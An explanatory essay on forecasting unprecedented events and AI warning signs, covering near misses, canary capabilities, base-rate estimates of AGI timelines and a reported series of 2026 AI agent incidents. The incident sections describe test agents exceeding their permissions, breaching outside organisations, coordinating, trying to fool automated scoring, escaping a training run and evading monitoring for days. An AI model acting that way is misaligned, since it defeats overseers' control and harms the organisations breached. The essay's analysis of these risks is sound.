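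Feedback can make growth speed up. For example, rising share prices attract buyers, who push prices up further. If a quantity took eight years to double, then four, then two, and so on, it would become infinite after 16 years. That can't happen, so the growth has to change before then. Sornette fits curves of this type to prices, adding oscillations that become faster as the end date approaches. Researchers have also used the approach to predict when pressure tanks for the Ariane rocket would rupture.

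A tank suits the method because it is fairly uniform and engineers can monitor it closely. Share prices are a harder case. The usual form of Sornette's curve has seven adjustable parameters, so it can fit many series that don't end in a crash. His theory also allows a bubble to deflate without a crash. Only forecasts made in advance and then scored, including the failures, can show that the method works.

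Accelerating curves in technology have the same ambiguity. The growth of nineteenth-century warships followed a hyperbola, which was a sound reason to expect that growth to change. But the curve could not be used to predict whether the change would be a breakthrough or a slowdown, and it turned out to be a slowdown.

### Weak signals

The business strategy writer Igor Ansoff argued in 1975 that firms wait too long for clear information about threats and should respond to weak signals, which *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) describes as early, incomplete and ambiguous indications of change. The response should grow as the information improves. A vague sense of threat might justify only closer observation and more flexible plans, while a firm that knows what form the threat will take can prepare specific measures.

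This suits an organisation that can take cheap first steps and has someone who understands the field. Yuan also cites research by Ilmola and Kuusi suggesting that organisations may miss signals that conflict with their assumptions or routines. But hardly anyone keeps a list of the weak signals that came to nothing, and Szilard's patent looks like an excellent signal today partly because we no longer read the patents for machines that never worked.

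Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, did count the failures. They collected 80,814 papers from five AI conferences held between 2017 and 2025 and looked for topics about to surge. A topic qualified if it was new, had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, had appeared at three or more of the conferences and had between 5 and 300 papers a year.

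They applied these criteria to 223 topics as of 2022, with this result:

| | Surged by 2025 | Did not surge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

A topic surged if its annual number of papers at least tripled. The criteria flagged 63% of surges, and 27% of flagged topics surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. Topics that surged were about 2.4 times as likely to have been flagged as topics that didn't, so this sign is much weaker than the one in the disaster example above.

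Several problems weaken even this result. Khanbayov and Kurban set their thresholds on data up to 2021, but they based their criteria partly on topics that surged in the test years, so the test wasn't fully blind. Their definition of a surge also ignores the growth of the field. The five conferences accepted 8,733 papers in 2022 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that merely kept its share would have grown 2.3-fold, most of the way to tripling. Khanbayov and Kurban acknowledge that they have only one retrospective test in one field. The topics they have flagged for 2026 to 2028, including AI agents and world models (learned simulations of an environment), will provide a better test.

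The method missed interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, because the term was too old to count as new. It would probably have missed neural networks in 2012 for the same reason. A method that selects for new terms can easily miss an old idea that suddenly starts to work.

### Predicting an ability during training

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Some abilities appear abruptly during this training even though the average error falls smoothly. In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tries to predict when one such ability will appear.

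Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the last time. It builds on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small models with the same design but different random starting conditions. The component appeared a median of 975 training steps before induction, or about 15% of the time induction took to appear. Models that developed the component earlier also developed induction earlier, in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training error predicted that order equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

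All the models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a fixed guess would not have been far wrong. The precursor narrowed this 1,750-step range to a window of about 300 steps. The ability appeared within the window in all 15 models that Howe had held back for testing, in 10 of 10 models with a changed design and training text, and in 9 of 10 that learned a different artificial language.

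But the gap was not always 975 steps. It became 2.3 times as long when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model adjusts at each step. The precursor still tended to come after about 84% of the steps it took to reach the ability. Under that rule, a precursor at step 5,000 implies that the ability will arrive around step 5,950. The proportional rule then passed a blind test on five new models.

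Howe also trained models that were blocked from acquiring the ability, to see whether the precursor would raise false alarms. It raised none in the original language. Howe then designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, and the precursor appeared in all ten blocked models. All ten false alarms disappeared when Howe counted the precursor as a warning only if the model also showed a slight copying ability. Across the experiments, the right version of the precursor gave no false alarms in 33 blocked models, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

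This is the best-measured warning sign in this section after the nuclear programme's, but its scope is narrow. Howe tested one ability in models with only two layers, and researchers already knew its precursor. For most of the abilities that worry people, nobody knows of a precursor. Howe adds that the developers of the largest models have a single training run to study and no deliberately blocked models for comparison. The forecast also applies only to a run already under way, so nobody can use it to predict what the models of the next decade will do.

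### How people read near misses

A good warning sign can fail if people draw the wrong lesson from it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in experiments published in 2008. In one, participants judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission failed.

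In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk. This can be reasonable, since surviving a storm is some evidence that a rover is sturdy. But these participants were told the odds of damage, so a few lucky escapes gave them little reason to feel safer than those odds implied.

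Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on what people notice. People tend to take fewer precautions if a near miss looks like a disaster that didn't happen, and more if it looks like one that almost happened.

Accident investigators are trained to see the second kind. In its *Annual Report for 2025*, the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) warns that a string of near misses will eventually lead to an accident, and cites a track worker who was struck and killed by a train in March 2026. This is true if the near misses continue and each could have ended in an accident. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one accident would reach 50% after 69 of them. Investigators can't tell from the warning alone which incident will be fatal.

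### The smoke-filled room

Other people also affect how we read a sign. Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of 24 students who were alone, 18 reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors who ignored it, only one in ten did.

The experimenters also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. Somebody reported the smoke in only three. If each student had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The students were apparently taking one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

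The result comes from only a few groups and doesn't mean that crowds never act. The podcast Skeptoid cites a study of video recordings in which at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of public conflicts. Intervention was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent or the early signs of a new technology.

### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

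Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this experiment in 2017 in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He notes that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm sounds because they all learn at once that leaving is acceptable, and nobody has to fear looking foolish. He argues that AGI will give many warning signs but no such shared signal, so people who plan to start safety work when AGI is clearly close would wait indefinitely.

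Several of his arguments are about why the signs will stay unclear:

- Inventions often seem decades away until shortly before they arrive, even to the people who make them.
- The date depends on what the leading group knows, and most experts are not in that group.
- Researchers always find their current work difficult, so difficulty tells them little about how far away AGI is. Better tools can make a hard task easy within about five years.
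- When a machine does something impressive, it often turns out that the task needed less intelligence than people had thought, so each success is open to dispute.

He also describes a conference panel whose members were confident that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were sure AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two panellists gave tentative answers. One predicted that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. A program reached about 90% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held, but only by months.

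Yudkowsky's first argument is weaker than he makes it. It relies on Wilbur Wright's remark that flight was fifty years away, which nobody recorded at the time, and on Fermi's doubts about a nuclear chain reaction, to which he still gave a 10% chance. The point about leading groups is stronger, because most physicists could not have predicted when the atomic bomb would arrive while the relevant work was secret.

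Yudkowsky's reading of the smoke experiment is also open to question. He thinks people hold back because they fear embarrassment, whatever they believe about the fire. But the students who had not reported the smoke told Latané and Darley in interviews that they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been covering up their embarrassment. But if they were sincere, the group had changed what they believed, and permission to leave would not have been enough to make them go.

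Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts work on discontinuities, replied to Yudkowsky in 2021 in *Beyond fire alarms*. She agrees that people can be less cautious when others are watching, but doubts that fear of embarrassment is the whole explanation. She also thinks he gives fire alarms too much importance, because most large risks have none and people deal with them anyway. Evidence accumulates, a few people speak up early though it hurts their reputations somewhat, and the discussion grows until action becomes normal. If she is right, the lack of a fire alarm does not set AI apart from other risks.

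Grace's account seems closer to how societies have usually come to take a risk seriously, but the process she describes takes time. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer, but governments did not agree to limit them until 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Physicists had less than seven years between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima.

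## Which warning signs has AI given, and what followed?

A warning sign is more convincing if somebody named it before it appeared, because then it wasn't chosen in hindsight. AI researchers have made several lists of such signs in advance, mostly abilities that AI systems would need before the technology became transformative.

### Milestones that would change researchers' minds

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI automating AI research. If that happens, each generation of systems could help build the next, and progress might speed up greatly. The interviewers often asked what evidence would change a participant's mind, and 22 interviews included some discussion of milestones or evidence.

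Coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. Several participants watched the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete. The non-profit METR measures it by how long the task takes a skilled human. One participant was waiting for it to reach 40 hours. METR put a leading model at 16 hours or more in spring 2026, but it considers its tests unreliable above 16 hours, so the 40-hour milestone is hard to check.

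In five interviews, participants mentioned demonstrations, such as success in mathematics competitions. AI models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that summer, but participants still disagreed about whether there was a clear path to automated research. One participant said that, in general, the more concrete you make such a threshold, the less closely it tracks the danger you are worried about.

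A forecasting researcher said that heavy internal-only use of very advanced systems would be a sign of rapid progress. This sign has partly appeared, because the model mainly responsible for the best-known AI incident of 2026 was a prototype that OpenAI had not released. Another participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which outsiders can't easily measure.

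The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of whom they found through papers on the subject or personal recommendations, and 14% agreed to take part. The number of people who named a milestone is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general would find convincing.

### Canary capabilities

Coal miners once took canaries underground because bad air affected the birds first. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024), a chapter first published in 2021, proposes a way to find abilities that could serve as early warnings for AI. Experts list the milestones on the way to some event, then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it makes possible. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or one that lies on the only route to something important.

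Cremer and Whittlestone tried this for AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They used interviews with 25 experts for the milestones but drew the arrows themselves, and they call the result far from definitive. It gave three candidate canaries:

- representing separate things and their properties in a way that lets a system recombine them;
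- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned;
- using concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

It is hard to say whether either of these canaries has occurred. On the map, the first underpins grammar and mathematical reasoning, and AI models now do well at both. Either the models have acquired that ability or they got there by a route the map left out, and their answers alone don't show which. The second canary, flexible memory, is just as unclear, because many systems can save notes and search them later, and people can disagree about whether that counts.

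An older list of warning signs was easier to check. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three "canaries": AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Such conversation systems now exist. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas. Whether AI can formulate its own learning problems is still debatable.

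Cremer and Whittlestone would rather have some false alarms than miss an important change, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary. They also admit that the idea assumes a time lag between the canary and what follows. A canary can arrive without any agreement about what to do next, as happened with conversation systems. None of these lists included an AI system breaking into another organisation's computers, the sign that drew the most attention in 2026.

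### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. The intruders were AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, whose hacking ability OpenAI had been testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Simon Blanchette and Emmanuelle Vaast of McGill University write in Down To Earth that about 1,200 agents had been in contact on a message board and some 700 joined the attack.

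OpenAI did not notice the attack until several days after it had ended. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently linked to hacking tests, and it found no effect on other customers' models or data. Its investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's answers. Blanchette and Vaast write that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the automatic scoring worked and how to fool it.

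Other companies then reported incidents of their own. At the end of July, Mousicos (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*, reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Meta disclosed a similar case. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded an agent that created fake identities and tried to get a software developer to approve malicious code. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* also names Google among the companies whose agents breached outside systems.

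In Australia, OpenAI's agents got into records held by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and probed at least three other government agencies. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably not have found out if OpenAI hadn't told them. The Western Journal is a partisan outlet, so its account warrants some caution. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California's later lawsuit against OpenAI also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

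Nobody has a reliable count of these incidents. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but had told the state's investigators of more than 80. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. These figures measure different things, and not all of the 80-plus cases were successful attacks.

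These figures depend largely on what companies choose to look for and disclose, unlike the counts of near misses at nuclear plants. In September, OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Part of any rise in reported incidents will therefore come from companies looking harder and disclosing more.

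### Precursors or badly run tests?

Some people see these incidents as precursors of a much larger disaster. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a September essay that a more capable swarm of agents behaving similarly could take over the whole internet. Such a disaster could plausibly have the same causes as these incidents, in which agents exceeded their permissions, worked together and escaped their developer's notice for days.

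The damage at Hugging Face may also have been small largely by luck. Hugging Face did not report that a safeguard had kept the agents away from other customers' data. The agents seem to have taken little because they were looking for material related to a test. If so, the attack fits the definition of a near miss, and a different task might have led to more harm.

The other reading is that these were ordinary security failures. OpenAI had asked the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, had reduced the main model's safeguards and had not isolated the test properly. If an agent hacks the wrong target under those conditions, that is weak evidence of how one would behave when helping an office worker with a spreadsheet. Most of the incidents came to light in evaluations, and companies can fix a faulty test. On this view, developers learned in 2026 to run hacking tests on properly sealed networks.

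An incident on 20 September makes the second reading harder to accept in full. After OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. A configuration error was again part of the cause. But when OpenAI then deliberately had agents try to break out of its restricted environments, they also found previously unknown software flaws, so correct settings alone would not have contained them.

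Both readings are partly right. Agents got out so often in 2026 because test conditions were poor, and their skill determined how much they could do once they were out. The ordinary reading implies that such incidents should become rare as companies seal off their tests. If they continue in well-isolated tests, or appear in products the public uses, that would be much better evidence that they are precursors.

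Blanchette and Vaast note that organisations often treat a warning that did no harm as proof that the risk is tolerable, as people do with near misses. People can also mistake ordinary failures for warning signs. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible, though he was 98% certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

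### What changed, and for how long

The pauses in development were short. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that by early September OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back some work over safety concerns, then resumed it after adding safeguards. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again after the incident of 20 September. It restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

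Some of the technical changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI blocked internet access during training, repaired the flaws that its agents had found and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. Outside checks on this work are incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

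On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. This could become the most important change, because outsiders would no longer have to rely on what the company chose to disclose. However, Inc. Russia reports that Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. Inc. Russia also mentions reports of a delay to a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed any link between the delay and the incidents.

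Governments have mostly relied on voluntary measures. In July OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in ability. In September the White House instead got the largest AI companies to promise to develop AI responsibly. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that the agreement is not binding. A separate voluntary scheme can give the federal government up to 30 days of early access to new models. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while publicly calling for a slower race.

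On the day that OpenAI announced the pilot programme, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under existing laws for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. The court has not yet tested the allegations. The state wants an injunction and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size, although courts can count violations in other ways. The injunction matters more, because OpenAI could reverse its internal rules on its own but not a court order.

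### A major incident within a year?

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately planning for the public anger that would follow an AI catastrophe. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months, according to the text republished in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Such an attack could come from agents that escape a test or from a person who misuses an available model.

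This is weak evidence, because Axios does not say how many insiders it asked or how confident they were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company runs exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat any of them as inevitable. Companies also rehearse for events they think unlikely, so planning alone does not show that anyone expects a catastrophe.

Amodei wrote in his essay that within the same 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could be *capable* of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that some security professionals think such warnings are overblown, and that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". Notch was objecting to the takeover of the internet, so a person could agree with him and still expect a damaging attack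 on a bank or a power company.

Other critics question the companies' motives. In June the AI researcher Gary Marcus called their talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing", an attempt to calm public hostility before selling shares, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Commercial motives are a good reason to discount a company's forecasts, but they aren't a reason to dismiss the July attack, which the victim disclosed before OpenAI did.

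### The Belfer Center pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center did this for a terrorist attack that uses AI and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the paper, told Harvard Gazette that there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but that it is hard to say when any particular event would happen.

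The paper is more definite about how an attack would happen. It says the attackers would probably use either a poorly protected commercial model or an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and alter it. A company that controls all access to its model can monitor conversations, ban users and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Users of an open-weight model can remove the refusals, and Casper says that Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models altered in this way.

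Casper also expects an open-weight model to match the hacking ability of the leading models of mid-2026 by around Christmas, because open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about six months. Many more people would then have access to the skill that the agents showed in July, with no company monitoring how they use it.

Specialists in terrorism are more sceptical. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These arguments are more convincing for exotic weapons than for hacking, where a free model that works well would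 be cheap and reliable.

### How the window could fail

Predictions with vague time windows are hard to test. In October 2025 Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said that state hackers would certainly automate their attacks from start to finish, and that the only question was whether it would take three, six or 12 months (Axios, *AI is about to supercharge cyberattacks*, 2025). Within a month, Anthropic announced that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool to automate most of a spying campaign. Venables can reasonably claim he was right, but a critic could reply that people still chose the targets and approved the main steps.

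The insiders' window ends on 9 October 2027, a year after the Axios report, but "major event" has no agreed meaning. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes an expert survey whose threshold for a catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a hundred times the Belfer Center's financial threshold. An attack that cost $5 billion would meet the Belfer Center's financial threshold but not the survey's.

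The Belfer thresholds are a fair test if they cover accidents with agents as well as terrorism. The window will have failed if, by 9 October 2027, there has been no event that passed either threshold and in which investigators found that AI did an essential part of the work. A power cut or banking failure that affected millions of people for several days should also count, since the insiders described that kind of event. The November outages would not count, and neither would the theft of data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, which Axios cites as an example of what one person with AI tools can do.

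If the window passes without a major event, that would be evidence against the insiders, but not proof that they were wrong. Suppose you interpret their view as an 80% chance of a major event by the end of the window, and give it the same weight as a sceptic's estimate of 5%. The weight on the insiders' view would then fall from 50% to 17% if no major event happened, and rise to 94% if one did. Amodei's claim needs a separate test, because a swarm could have the ability he describes without anyone using it.

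## How can a time window be estimated for something that has never happened?

The insiders who expected a major AI event within 6 to 12 months relied on their own judgement. A forecaster who distrusts such judgement can start instead from the number of years in which people tried to bring something about and failed. Dividing successes by years then gives an annual chance of zero, which can't be right for anything possible.

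### A constant hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose it is 2% a year and never changes. The chance of getting through ten years without the event is 0.98^10, or 82%, so the event has an 18% chance of happening in that time. Over thirty years the chance is 45% (1 − 0.98^30). Multiplying 2% by 30 would give 60%, which is too high because the 2% applies to each year only if the event hasn't already happened.

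By the same arithmetic, the chance that the event has happened reaches 10% after about 5 years, 50% after 34 and 90% after 114. The middle 80% of the probability therefore lies between 5 and 114 years from now, a window more than a century wide even when you know the rate exactly.

Nobody knows the yearly rate for a technology that has never existed, and this uncertainty changes the estimate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 4% or zero. The chance of the event next year is 2%, the same as if the rate were known to be 2%, but the chance over thirty years is 35% rather than 45%. If those thirty years pass without the event, the chance that the rate is 4% falls from 50% to 23%, and the chance of the event in the following year is only 0.9%. Failures are evidence that the technology is hard to achieve, and the strength of that evidence depends on which rates were considered plausible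 at the start.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely at the start. If the rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)^n, and the average of this over all values of r is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m failures by the chance of n failures gives the chance of m more failures after the first n. It is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the formula that Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, give for Laplace's rule. The chance of a success within m more years is then

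m / (n + m + 1).

For a single year this is 1/(n + 2), as if you had added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Laplace's example was the sunrise. According to the philosopher of science John Norton, Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long. That is about 1.8 million days, which gives a chance of about 1 in 1.8 million that the sun won't rise tomorrow.

People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, so by 2026 the field had gone 70 years without AGI. Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI at 1/72 (1.4%) in the next year and 10/81 (12%) in the next ten years.

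The main problem with the rule is that it gives any event a 50% chance in the first year. Under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives two more examples. By the end of 1949 both the United States and the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, so the rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war during 1950. It would also have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year of its construction. People had good reasons from the start to think these events unlikely, and the rule leaves those reasons out. It works better when a long record is the main evidence you have.

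The answer also depends on how you divide up time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while the other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Sevilla and Erdil's solution is equivalent to making the trials infinitely short, which makes the chance of an event within t years, after T years without one, t/(T + t).

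For AGI this gives 10/80, or 12.5%, so the choice of unit hardly matters after 70 years. It mattered a lot in 1956, when Laplace's rule would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 50% with ten-year trials and 99% with monthly trials. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version still overestimates the chance of success when the record is short and there was good reason to expect a long wait.

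### Gott's argument

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached almost the same formula from a different starting point. In 1969 he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and assumed that he was seeing it at a random moment in its life. This meant there was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of that life. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

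Gott's method gives an 80% chance that the future duration is between one ninth and nine times the past duration. Seventy years without AGI would then continue for another 8 to 630 years, with a median of 70. Laplace's rule gives 8 to 640 years, with a median of 71. The results are close because Gott's assumption leads to the same probability, t/(T + t), as Laplace's rule with very short trials, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

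The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott ignores everything an observer could find out about the thing itself. For example, Gott's rule gives a woman of 90 an even chance of living to 180. Caves later concluded in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that the assumption of a random moment is irrelevant to such predictions. If you visited many walls at random moments, Gott's 50% window would be right for about half of your visits. But Gott was making a prediction about a wall that was eight years old, and the future of eight-year-old walls depends on how long walls of that kind usually last, which you can't learn from assuming a random moment.

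Caves's objection is correct and also applies to Laplace's rule. Any such formula includes an assumption about how long things of this kind take, so it is better to choose that assumption explicitly.

### Davidson's first-trial probability

Davidson (2021) did this for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He kept Laplace's single imaginary success, which he calls a virtual success, but replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability p, the chance of success in the first year of serious effort. If p is 1/300, it is as if you had already seen one success and 299 failures.

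After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(1/p + n). The chance of one more failure is therefore (1/p + n − 1)/(1/p + n). When you multiply these fractions for m years in a row, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of success within m more years is then

m / (1/p + n + m − 1).

With p = 1/2, this formula is Laplace's rule. With p = 1/300, n = 70 and m = 10, it gives a probability of 10/379, or about 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule.

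Failures lower the estimate faster when the number of virtual successes is smaller. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, fifty failures reduce it to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought the change was too small with ten and too large with a tenth, and preferred values between a half and one.

He chose p by looking at four reference classes, or groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way:

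| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | weakly |
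| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The optimistic 1/50 comes from assuming an even chance of success within 50 years of effort, and 1/300 from assuming a 25% chance within 100 years. Davidson listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out projects that never finished, which he tried to correct for in the 1/300. He set an upper limit of 1/100 because if fields are working on ten transformative technologies and each has a high yearly chance of success, we should expect several of them every few decades, which is more than history suggests.

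Davidson settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for the first-trial probability, with a central value of 1/300. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a widely read summary, gives his best guess for this probability as 4%, but this must be a mistake, because 4% is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036. With 64 failed years by 2020 and 16 more to 2036, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 4.2% chance (16/379), which matches the 4% in the summary's own table. A first-trial probability of 4% would give a 15% chance (16/104).

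### Years, researchers and computing power

A calendar year is not the only way to define a trial. If more people work on a problem, or use more powerful computers, you might expect more progress in a year. Davidson therefore tried three definitions:

| One trial is | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| a calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| a 1% increase in all the research ever done on AI | 2% | 8% | 15% |
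| a 1% increase in the most computation used to develop one AI system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The figures are chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020.

The research definition doubles the central estimate because AI research was growing unusually fast. Davidson treated 1/300 as suitable for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, but the number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, AI research goes through as many 1% increases in one year as an ordinary field does in about 2.5 years. The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159 failures and the next 16 years as 40 more trials, which gives a probability of 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

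Using the computation definition requires a forecast of spending. Davidson assumed that computation would become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and that the most expensive training run would by then cost $100 million on a cautious view or $100 billion on an aggressive one. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, which already exceeded the cautious figure for 2036.

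For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each definition a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This gave about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he considered reasonable gave between 1% and 18% for 2036, and each end of that range combines several choices that push the estimate in the same direction. He also calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, so the lower figure now applies for anyone who thinks AGI does not yet exist.

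### The possibility that it never happens

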